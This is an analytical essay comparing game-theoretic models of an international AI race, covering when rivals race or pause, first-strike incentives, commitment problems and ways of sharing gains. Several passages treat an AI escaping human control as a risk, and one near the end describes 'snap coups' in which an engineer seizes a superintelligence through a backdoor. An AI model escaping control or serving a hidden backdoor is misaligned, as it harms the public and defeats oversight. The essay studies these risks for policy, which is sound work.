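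MAIM mostly concerns a state attacking to prevent its rival from getting ahead. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND analysis of three scenarios, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack is relatively more likely when a state already has a monopoly on AGI and wants to keep it. If so, the leader might be the one to attack, and restraint would not protect the rival.

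Mazarr returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* after Hendrycks and Khoja replied. He still thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, because it requires both sides to stand ready to make one. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment when one state could seize control. He would rely on restraint and resilience instead of threats.

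In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience. They want the United States to deter attacks on its AI industry by making the industry better able to withstand them. In the sabotage example, cutting the chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent lowers the highest risk of war a rival would accept from 29 to 17 per cent. Fewer rivals would then attack, but a builder seeking permanent rule would have less to fear from them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secretive and heavily protected race to end in panic and uncontrolled escalation.

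## How the risk of catastrophe decides which game is being played

People who disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken often disagree mainly about how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, how bad that would be, and how much safer everyone would be if one state stayed out. In several recent models, changing these quantities moves the same two states from one game to another.

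### What haste gains and what it costs

The simplest of these is the one-shot model that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI first. Without knowing the other's choice, each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, with less effort put into reducing risk. Restraint means building more carefully, so one country still comes first even if both hold back.

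The model has four quantities:

- *A* is what AGI is worth to the country that gets it first.
- *B* is what it is worth to the other country, so *A* − *B* is the first-mover advantage.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first although its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

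The cost is an average, so a disaster that would cost 40 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening gives *c* = 4. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. The payoffs are therefore:

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

Suppose the rival holds back. By racing, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it pays *c*. It races if

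(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

We will call the left side the racer's edge. If the rival races instead, the country suffers *c* whatever it does, so it always does better by racing too, which gains it the whole edge. Both countries also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, because the only difference between them is that mutual racing brings *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the edge is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if *c* is larger.

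With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the edge is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. A cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma:

| c = 1 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

A cost of 4 produces a stag hunt:

| c = 4 | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
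| **Country 1 races** | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

Under the formula, the risk can offset the first-mover advantage without being as large, although Abraham and colleagues sum up their result as a comparison between the two. Acceleration can at most turn an even chance of winning into a certainty, so the edge is always less than half of the first-mover advantage. In the example, a cost of 2.4 is enough to offset an advantage of 8. If cutting corners hardly helped a country to win, a smaller cost would be enough. With *x* at 0.45, the edge falls to 0.4, and even the first matrix's cost of 1 would produce a stag hunt.

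A country just inside the stag hunt will behave much like one in a prisoner's dilemma unless it has excellent evidence about its rival. In this model, the trust threshold, which is how sure a country must be of its rival before it holds back, is the edge divided by the cost. At a cost of 2.5, just past the switch to a stag hunt, the threshold is 96 per cent. It falls to 60 per cent at a cost of 4 and to 10 per cent at a cost of 24.

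### A threshold for the chance of doom

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by the philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen on the forum LessWrong, expresses the danger as a probability. It replies to Hunter Ash, who thinks that nuclear deterrence has no parallel in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them. If AI is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, Ash argues, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and a state that has held back from building one cannot retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

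In Papenhausen's model, nothing happens if both sides hold back, and each gets 0. A side that wins with a controllable AI gets *W*, and the loser gets −*W*. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides get *D*, a large negative number, and the chance of this is *q*. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Only the winner's AI matters, because Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any other. Writing |*D*| for the size of the loss, the payoffs are:

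R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − q|D|

S = −(1 − q)W − q|D|

P = −q|D|

Racing alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe, *q*, exceeds *W* / (*W* + |*D*|). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

| How bad doom is, compared with how good winning is | Chance of doom at which the game changes |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

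Ash's 50 per cent is therefore right only for someone who thinks doom is as bad as winning is good. If winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9, racing alone is worth 0.5 on average at a 5 per cent risk of doom, and −1 at a 20 per cent risk.

The payoff for losing does not affect the level of risk at which the game changes, because a state that races alone cannot lose to its rival. Papenhausen correctly infers that fear of defeat can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But if losing were worse, a state would need to be more confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Ash also worries that a rival will build in secret and succeed. That worry is about trust, so it still applies in a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state facing an 11 per cent risk of catastrophe has to be 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. At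 a 20 per cent risk, it has to be 44 per cent sure.

If losing the race is less bad than winning is good, a third game appears when the risk of catastrophe is very low. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets −0.5, and catastrophe is still worth −9. Below a risk of about 2.7 per cent, the two sides are in deadlock, because both would rather race than have nobody build. Between about 2.7 and 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent they are in a stag hunt.

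Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be possible. One reader objected that *W* might be far larger than Papenhausen supposes, because superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. If winning were as good as catastrophe is bad, the threshold would return to 50 per cent. Papenhausen answered that hardly anyone in government thinks about life extension when making these decisions, though company chiefs may. The reader replied that governments would start to take life extension seriously at about the same time as extinction. If so, a government that came to believe in superintelligence would give more weight to both, and the threshold might not fall much.

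### A danger that cancels out

In both models, a state that expects its rival to race faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it races or not, so that risk doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how this can lead states to deploy at an expected loss. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost everyone 100, deployment costs 1 and the loser gets nothing. A state that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't will deploy for any prize above 1.1. But deploying is better on average than a world in which nobody deploys only if the prize exceeds 12.2. The paper calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the disaster raises the top of the range to 23.3 and leaves the bottom unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss.

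This seems to contradict the result from Abraham and colleagues at RAND, in which a higher cost makes restraint stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains that the RAND model covers a choice made before the race begins, while its own players already assume that their rival will accelerate. Both findings appear in RAND's second matrix. A country that is sure its rival will hold back loses 1.6 by racing, and would lose more if the cost were higher. If it is sure its rival will race, it gains 2.4 by racing too, even if the cost is 400. A higher cost can therefore help protect an agreement that states already trust, but it gives them no reason to stop racing once each expects the other to continue.

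The same cancellation rules out chicken, in which a state must prefer yielding to racing when the other state races. Neither model allows this preference, because a single racer already creates the whole risk, so yielding does not reduce it. The appendix to RAND's report lists conditions for chicken but calls them unrealistic. The slower country would have to be more likely to win (*x* above one half), and either second place would have to be worth more than first or the cost of haste would have to be negative.

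Making second place worth more than first does not produce chicken. If a slower country is likelier to come first but second place is the better prize, racing still improves a country's prospects, so the edge remains positive. Chicken requires a negative edge and an even more negative cost, which would mean that racing makes the world safer. The model's result on chicken therefore comes from its assumption of a fixed cost and is not evidence about AI. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among their limitations and say that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk.

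### What a second racer adds

The example below shows how it would change if the risk in Papenhausen's model depended on the number of racers. The figures are illustrative, not estimates. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −10.

| Risk with one racer | Risk with two | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.45 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0.45 | 0 | −2 | −1.45 | Chicken |
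| 15% | 15% | −0.65 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.35 | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 30% | −0.65 | 0 | −3 | −2.35 | Harmony |

With these payoffs, if its rival holds back, a state would race as long as the risk of catastrophe with one racer is below about 9 per cent. If its rival races, the state's choice depends mostly on how much its own entry would add to the risk. In the top half of the table, it would hold back if entering added more than 9.5 percentage points. In the bottom half, the threshold is 8.5 points.

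Papenhausen noticed part of this, writing in a reply to a reader that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, harmony might cover the whole upper range of risk. Chicken appears at lower levels of risk, where a lone racer's risk is small enough to be tempting.

The race is a game of chicken only if the second racer adds more risk than the first, so that the total more than doubles. This is because a state will race alone only if the prize outweighs the risk from one racer, and will yield to a racer only if the extra risk from a second outweighs the same prize. Two equally dangerous projects that could each fail independently would not meet this condition. If each had a 5 per cent chance of causing doom, the total would be 9.75 per cent, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent each, the total would be about 28 per cent, and the game would be harmony. For the race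 to be chicken, competition itself has to create danger, for instance by making both sides careless, as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, or by bringing them closer to war.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, arrives at a similar pattern from a different set-up. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one again. Whoever starts such a process gains 1, and the process does expected damage *r* to both players. If two processes do twice the damage of one, the result depends on *r*:

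- At *r* = 1/4, both players start the process and are better off than if neither had.
- At *r* = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- At *r* = 3/2, starting the process hurts whoever starts it, so restraint is dominant.

Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second process adds no damage. This would be true if self-improving AI was certain either to end humanity or to leave it unharmed, no matter who built it, and nobody knew which. The game at *r* = 3/2 then becomes a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the extremes. If a second process added half as much damage as the first, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for *r* between 2/3 and 1, a stag hunt between 1 and 2, and harmony above 2.

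Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one neighbour's candles will burn down the building, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles might as well light some too. Conitzer calls the equilibrium in which both light candles crazy, and can think of only one good reason anyone would end up in it. Both neighbours used to light tiny candles safely, and when the shops had only large ones left, each still expected the other to carry on. AI developers may likewise expect one another to press ahead with self-improving systems because they always pressed ahead with weaker ones. If habit sustains this expectation, a clear public break with past practice might do more to change it than another warning about the risk.

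### A leader and a laggard

All these rivals are evenly matched. Roussel and colleagues let one of them be ahead, and ask when a pause on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. Their model has five variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power and research.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
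- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, governs how easily the state that is behind can win anyway.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racer that wins therefore has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the two states are otherwise equally capable, the one that races has an 82 per cent chance of winning when σ is 0.1, and 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

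If two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). These payoffs are equal when *C* is about 1.6, and above that neither state wants to break a mutual pause. A state will pause even against a racer only if *C* reaches about 8.9.

| Two equal states, W = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
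| A mutual pause is stable if C is above | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pausing is dominant if C is above | 8.9 | 2.2 |

The general formulas use *b* for (1 − *s*) / σ and *p* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same move. A state keeps to a mutual pause if

C > W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × p − 1,

and pauses against a racer if

C > sW / (1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × p − 1.

The second threshold is high at σ = 0.1 because yielding hardly makes the world safer. A lone racer usually wins, so the risk of catastrophe is still 12 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race. At σ = 0.2 the pausing state wins more often, and the risk with one racer falls to 10 per cent.

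According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven about the paper, a moratorium becomes stable when the expected payoff of racing turns negative. In the model, it becomes stable earlier, when *C* reaches 1.6. A state that races alone can still expect a payoff of 0.5 at that point, but this is no more than it would get by not racing.

These figures agree with Papenhausen's better than they seem to, because the two scales have different zeros. Papenhausen sets zero at a world where nobody builds, whereas Roussel and colleagues set it at losing to a rival that takes everything. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, measured from Papenhausen's zero, then *C* is 4 on Roussel and colleagues' scale. Two equal states would then be in a stag hunt at σ = 0.1 and in harmony at σ = 0.2. If σ shrinks towards zero, so that a racer always beats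 an equal that pauses, a mutual pause becomes stable at a *C* of 2.3, the same value that Papenhausen's formula gives for a 15 per cent risk.

Depending on which thresholds *C* exceeds, the rivals are in one of four "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome | Corresponding game |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Includes the prisoner's dilemma |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Stag hunt |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Harmony, if the rivals are equal |
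| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None with equal rivals |

Subversion arises because *p* differs between the leader and the laggard. A leader that would probably win anyway gains little by cutting corners, while the laggard has little to lose by doing so. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and *C* is 2. If both make the same move, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time.

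| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other side does, the leader does better to pause and the laggard to race. In effect, the leader has the payoffs of harmony and the laggard those of a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader accepts roughly a one-in-three chance that the laggard safely takes the whole prize, and a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, because racing would be even more dangerous.

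With this lead, Subversion covers values of *C* from about 1.4 to 3.6. Below that range both sides race, and above it both pause. A bigger lead protects the leader but doesn't stop the laggard from racing. If the gap doubles to 0.4, a laggard that races against a pausing leader wins only 8 per cent of the time, but it still races at any *C* up to about 4.1. Aschenbrenner hoped that a country two years ahead would have enough of a lead to stop for safety. On these numbers it would, but its rival would use the time to catch up.

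A leader also pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety, so the follower can catch up without increasing it. Once the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far ahead of what is safe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard never stops at parity because it makes one choice and keeps to it. Whether a leader can safely wait therefore depends a good deal on whether its rival would stop once it catches up.

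Two features of the four-worlds model make its exact thresholds hard to rely on. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins, so σ behaves more like luck in a contest. Real doubt about whether anyone could build a superintelligence would shrink the prize and the danger together. The model also uses one number for two things, because the 15 per cent is both the risk that a racer takes and the speed that it gains. Changing it moves the two thresholds in opposite directions:

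| Risk taken by a racer (equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Mutual pause stable above | Pausing dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C = 2.9 | C = 5.2 |
| 15% | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 30% | C = 0.6 | C = 21.3 |

The more recklessly states would race, the easier a mutual pause is to keep, because a state that broke it would run a greater risk of catastrophe. But pausing alone also becomes much harder, because the reckless rival would almost certainly win the race.

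### Beliefs that nobody can measure well

In most of these models, selfish states can have good reason to hold back if the shared danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh find the same sequence over time. Firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and in between either can be an equilibrium. The models of RAND, Papenhausen, Conitzer, and Roussel and colleagues all generously assume that mutual restraint carries no risk of catastrophe and that a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally. In RAND's model and in Roussel and colleagues', one side still wins when both hold back, so mutual restraint makes the outcome safer without preventing one side's supremacy. Only Papenhausen's and Conitzer's models let restraint mean that nobody builds.

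Nobody has the numbers needed to tell which game a real pair of states is playing. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in one large survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. These estimates cover how AI will turn out overall, but the model depends on the extra risk that a state takes by racing instead of pausing, which could be much smaller if the technology is dangerous at any speed. The same problem affects Papenhausen's use of the figures from Amodei and Musk. The risk that a second racer adds, which distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from chicken, is even harder to estimate.

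More expert discussion may not settle the matter soon, because people who don't agree on what the catastrophe is can hardly agree on its probability. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, Conitzer joined a group that had to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement to make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members differed so widely because they were imagining different events.

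Governments act on the risk they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue has been rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the network of safety institutes that followed. None of this shows how a government would weigh catastrophe against supremacy. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* observes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were issuing warnings. States could have become more afraid without their fear reaching the threshold, in which case their behaviour would show little sign of it until it did.

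Fear of disaster can also make a state more likely to deploy if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose the disaster again means a loss of 100, and a government puts its own chance of building a safe system at 90 per cent and its rival's at 80. If it believes the rival will deploy unless it does so first, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10. It would then accept a loss of 1 to deploy even if winning brought no other benefit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. Two governments may both have this incentive because each believes its own system is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

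Beliefs about the danger are also slow to correct. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post that treats the race as a lasting prisoner's dilemma, compares it with overfishing. Everyone can see a fishery collapse, and the collapse shrinks the reward for cheating, whereas an alignment failure inside a rival's laboratory may be invisible and a lead in AI tends to grow with use. The post says the game could still become a stag hunt if the people racing came to believe that they would lose control of what they built. This would take evidence and persuasion, and each side would have to know that the other had changed its mind.

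RAND's two matrices show why one country's change of mind is not enough to prevent a race. If Country 1 concludes that the shared cost is 4 but knows that Country 2 still thinks it is 1, Country 1 will race too. It will expect a payoff of 2, even though it believes each country would get 6 if neither raced.

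## When the danger is one side's permanent rule

In RAND's matrices, the harm that might deter a country from racing affects both countries. Most of the case for a stag hunt depends on such shared harms. A state that races alone might lose control of its AI, so it has reason to fear even winning. AI-enabled lock-in, by contrast, harms everyone except the group that achieves it, and that group may see it as the reason to race. A government that would sign a treaty because it feared losing control of AI might no longer want one once its engineers could keep AI under control.

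### What is left if AI can be controlled

Katzke and Futerman see three dangers in winning, which are war, the AI escaping control, and a takeover at home. Reliable control would remove only the danger of escape. War would still hurt the winner, so a high enough risk of war could make racing alone a bad choice. But that risk depends on what the rival is willing to do, and a government could persuade itself that the rival would never go to war. Whether a takeover at home counts as a loss depends on who is making the decision.

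The earlier illustration gave winning a value of 1, losing −1 and doom −10. Suppose instead that losing is permanent and worth −8, nearly as bad as doom.

| Risk with one racer | Risk with two | T | R | P | S | Game when losing is −1 | Game when losing is −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.45 | 0 | −3.83 | −8.10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0.45 | 0 | −4.80 | −8.10 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
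| 15% | 15% | −0.65 | 0 | −4.48 | −8.30 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 30% | −0.65 | 0 | −5.45 | −8.30 | Harmony | Stag hunt |

T is unchanged, since a lone racer cannot lose to its rival. S falls about twice as far as P, because a state that joins the race still wins half the time. Racing is now the better response to a rival that races in every row.

At a 15 per cent risk that doesn't depend on the number of racers, the game is still a stag hunt, but the trust threshold rises from about 57 to about 85 per cent. The case that used to be harmony becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of 81 per cent.

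Chicken disappears because neither state would now yield. In that row, a state does better by yielding only if defeat is no worse than −2, a fifth as bad as doom. With defeat at −8, a state would prefer to yield only if a second racer raised the risk of doom from 5 per cent to more than about 71 per cent.

People have disagreed sharply about whether catastrophe is worse than an enemy's rule. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton said slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, that thinking like the slogan's could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The game is chicken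 only if at least one government is closer to Compton's view and would rather yield than risk catastrophe.

### How safer AI can undo an agreement

With no risk of catastrophe, the payoffs are T = 1, R = 0, P = −3.5 and S = −8, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would still benefit from an agreement, because a race gives each an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 8. But either would break the agreement if it could do so safely.

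The next table keeps defeat at −8 and assumes that a second racer adds no risk.

| Risk of doom | Payoff from racing alone (T) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.30 | 58% |
| 15% | −0.65 | 85% |
| 10% | −0.10 | 98% |
| 5% | 0.45 | None is high enough |
| 0% | 1.00 | None is high enough |

If two states are each 70 per cent sure that the other will hold back, both hold back when the risk of doom is 30 per cent, and each gets 0. If safety research then halves the risk, the confidence each state needs to hold back rises to 85 per cent. Both now race and expect −4.48 each, so the research has left them worse off.

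This isn't a good reason to stop safety research. Safety research helps states that are racing anyway, and nobody knows whether real governments are holding back because they fear their own machines. But this does suggest that an agreement based on that fear may not last, and that its members should build up inspection and penalties while the fear remains.

### Leaders who prize their own permanence

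A more attractive victory, unlike a worse defeat, raises T, so it can start a race even between states that trust each other completely. A ruler who could hold office indefinitely and pass it on to a copy of himself might value victory at far more than 1.

| Value of winning (losing is −8, doom −10) | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Risk below 9% | Risk above 9% |
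| 5 | Never | Below 33% | Above 33% |
| 10 | Below 9% | 9% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 20 | Below 38% | 38% to 67% | Above 67% |

The two rulers in the last row would rather race each other for permanent rule than share the world, even at a one-in-three risk of doom.

A government may not value domination so highly. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a country with a great lead in AI could simply grow and invent faster than its adversaries, and would give something up by becoming a tyrant instead. A government that wants wealth and safety could have most of what it wants without ruling anyone else. Such high values are most plausible for a leader or party that wants power for its own sake or expects to lose everything on leaving office.

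### Why a winner's promise is hard to believe

Defeat is worth −8 only if the loser expects the winner to subjugate it, so a believable promise not to do so would remove much of the fear behind the race. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war destroys things both sides value and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One of his answers, the commitment problem, also explains why such promises fail. A state may be unable to bind itself to a bargain that it will later have the power and incentive to break.

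Powell (2006) models this in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two states divide a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory. They are equally strong today, but one will soon be certain to win any war. War destroys 20 per cent of the benefits.

1. If the declining state attacks now, it has an even chance of winning the 80 per cent that survives, which is worth 40 per cent on average.
2. If it waits, the rising state will be able to take 80 per cent by force and will accept no less in a negotiation. The declining state will get 20 per cent.
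3. Both would prefer a permanent promise of equal shares to a war now. But the rising state will gain by breaking that promise as soon as it is strong enough, and the declining state knows it.

The declining state therefore attacks. If Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of victory and *d* is the fraction that war destroys, a patient state attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

Here Δ is 0.5, so the declining state gains by attacking as long as war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would probably destroy more, in which case the state would give in. However, the model assumes that a later war would be just as destructive. A decisive advantage might let its holder win with little destruction and leave the loser with almost nothing, which would justify a more destructive war today. The model also treats losing everything as the worst possible outcome, so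 it can't represent a government that would rather live under foreign rule than have its cities destroyed.

In Fearon's account, war can occur even when neither side is mistaken or unusually greedy. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if nobody would ever invade it. This limits what inspection can do, because even an accurate report of what a rival has built could make an attack more likely by confirming that the balance of power was about to shift.

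Fearon finds the same logic in Europe before 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but such a promise was so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth making. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to Stalin, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and war followed. Fearon thinks fear of decline usually makes war more likely in combination with other causes and seldom causes it alone.

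*Demonstrating Restraint* describes two ways decisive AI would make the problem worse. The "power shift" problem is that penalties that matter to a country today might not matter to it later. Other states can normally punish a broken promise by refusing to trade or cooperate, but that would hardly affect a country that no longer needed them. The "type shift" problem is that the country's intentions may change. Voters may replace the leaders who made the promise, or the leaders may find that they like dominance more than they expected.

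Still, the loser doesn't have to be certain of its safety. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is about to get one, or that the leader would use it to destroy other states' independence. If the rival gives the first an even chance, and each of the others an even chance assuming those before it are true, it sees a one-in-eight chance of subjugation. With subjugation at −8 and every other result at 0, losing is worth −1 on average, and at a 15 per cent risk of doom the trust threshold falls back to 57 per cent. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so that the promise has to hold only until then.

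A balance between two armed states can fail even if neither is growing stronger relative to the other. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two together spend on guarding against each other. If they spent 16 per cent of everything they had on this, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 15 per cent. Permanent victory would end that spending, so an AI agreement that would always be expensive to police gives each side another reason to want to win.

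### Sharing the gains

The simplest remedy is for whoever gets superintelligence to promise the others a share, but it is difficult to make that promise believable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, says that a believable offer of shared abundance would be very attractive compared with risking nuclear war.

Suppose that a generous winner leaves the loser as well off as if nobody had built anything, which is worth 0, and a harsh one leaves it at −8. At a 15 per cent risk of doom, the trust threshold depends on how likely each state thinks generosity is:

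| Chance that the winner is generous | Average value of losing | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8 | 85% |
| 50% | −4 | 77% |
| 90% | −0.8 | 54% |

A promise to share the benefits achieves little if the other side only half believes it. Even a fully believed promise doesn't reduce the temptation to race, because T depends on the value of winning. If AI were perfectly safe, two states that each expected the other to be generous would still both prefer to win and do the sharing. To reduce that temptation, sharing would have to lower the winner's gain as well as limit the loser's loss.

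*Demonstrating Restraint* considers doing this with an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it turns on other states. Money would be a poor deposit, because a sum that matters now might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Chips might work better. The leader could keep many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its word. A leader with superior weapons might take the chips back, but it would have to strike the host and its victim at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

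The deposit also can't have a fixed return date, because an aggressive leader could wait for it. One alternative is to return it a set time after the leader reaches some level of AI, which would give rivals a period of relative safety to negotiate or catch up. This guarantee, though modest, may be enough for a state only a few years behind.

### A joint project

If rivals built the first superintelligence together, none of them would lose the race to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the plans for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. According to the paper, these proposals would probably face some of the same obstacles.

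The commitment problem helps explain what such a project could achieve. Fearon observes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack on it. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Sharing the model itself, or the chips that run it, works the same way. It gives the partner power of its own, which the partner can use if the other side breaks its word, whereas a promise to share the profits leaves the partner dependent on goodwill.

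Powell adds that the size of each shift in power matters. He discusses Fearon's earlier result about states that bargain over land that confers military strength. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight, although one may gradually gain a great deal. A sudden jump can cause war. In Powell's version, where war destroys 20 per cent of the benefits, a jump is certain to cause war only if it changes the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points. Partners would therefore do well to develop and distribute capabilities in small stages. A project that stayed harmless for years and then suddenly produced a decisive system would be much harder to share.

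The partners could still fight over the finished system. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because the victim may be dead. Suppose the partner who strikes first has an 80 per cent chance of seizing the joint system, leaving the other with 20 per cent. Powell's formula for first-strike advantages then implies that no division of the benefits can keep both partners loyal unless a fight would destroy at least 37.5 per cent of what is at stake.

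| Chance of winning for the partner that moves first | Loyalty is possible only if a fight destroys at least |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 65% | 23% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 47% |

A good design would therefore make surprise less useful, for instance by spreading the hardware so that neither partner could run the system alone. Even if two governments shared a project fairly, both could lose it to its own staff. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence subverts every existing political and military authority. An engineer might do this through a backdoor, a hidden way of taking control of the system.

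### Agreements that AI enforces

Advanced AI might also provide the enforcement that states lack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that autonomous AI agents could serve as commitment devices by carrying out actions that depend on complicated conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma with no risk of catastrophe, suppose each state could hand control of its chips to a system that held back if and only if the other state had installed the same system. Each would then get 0 instead of −3.5, without having to trust the other's leaders.

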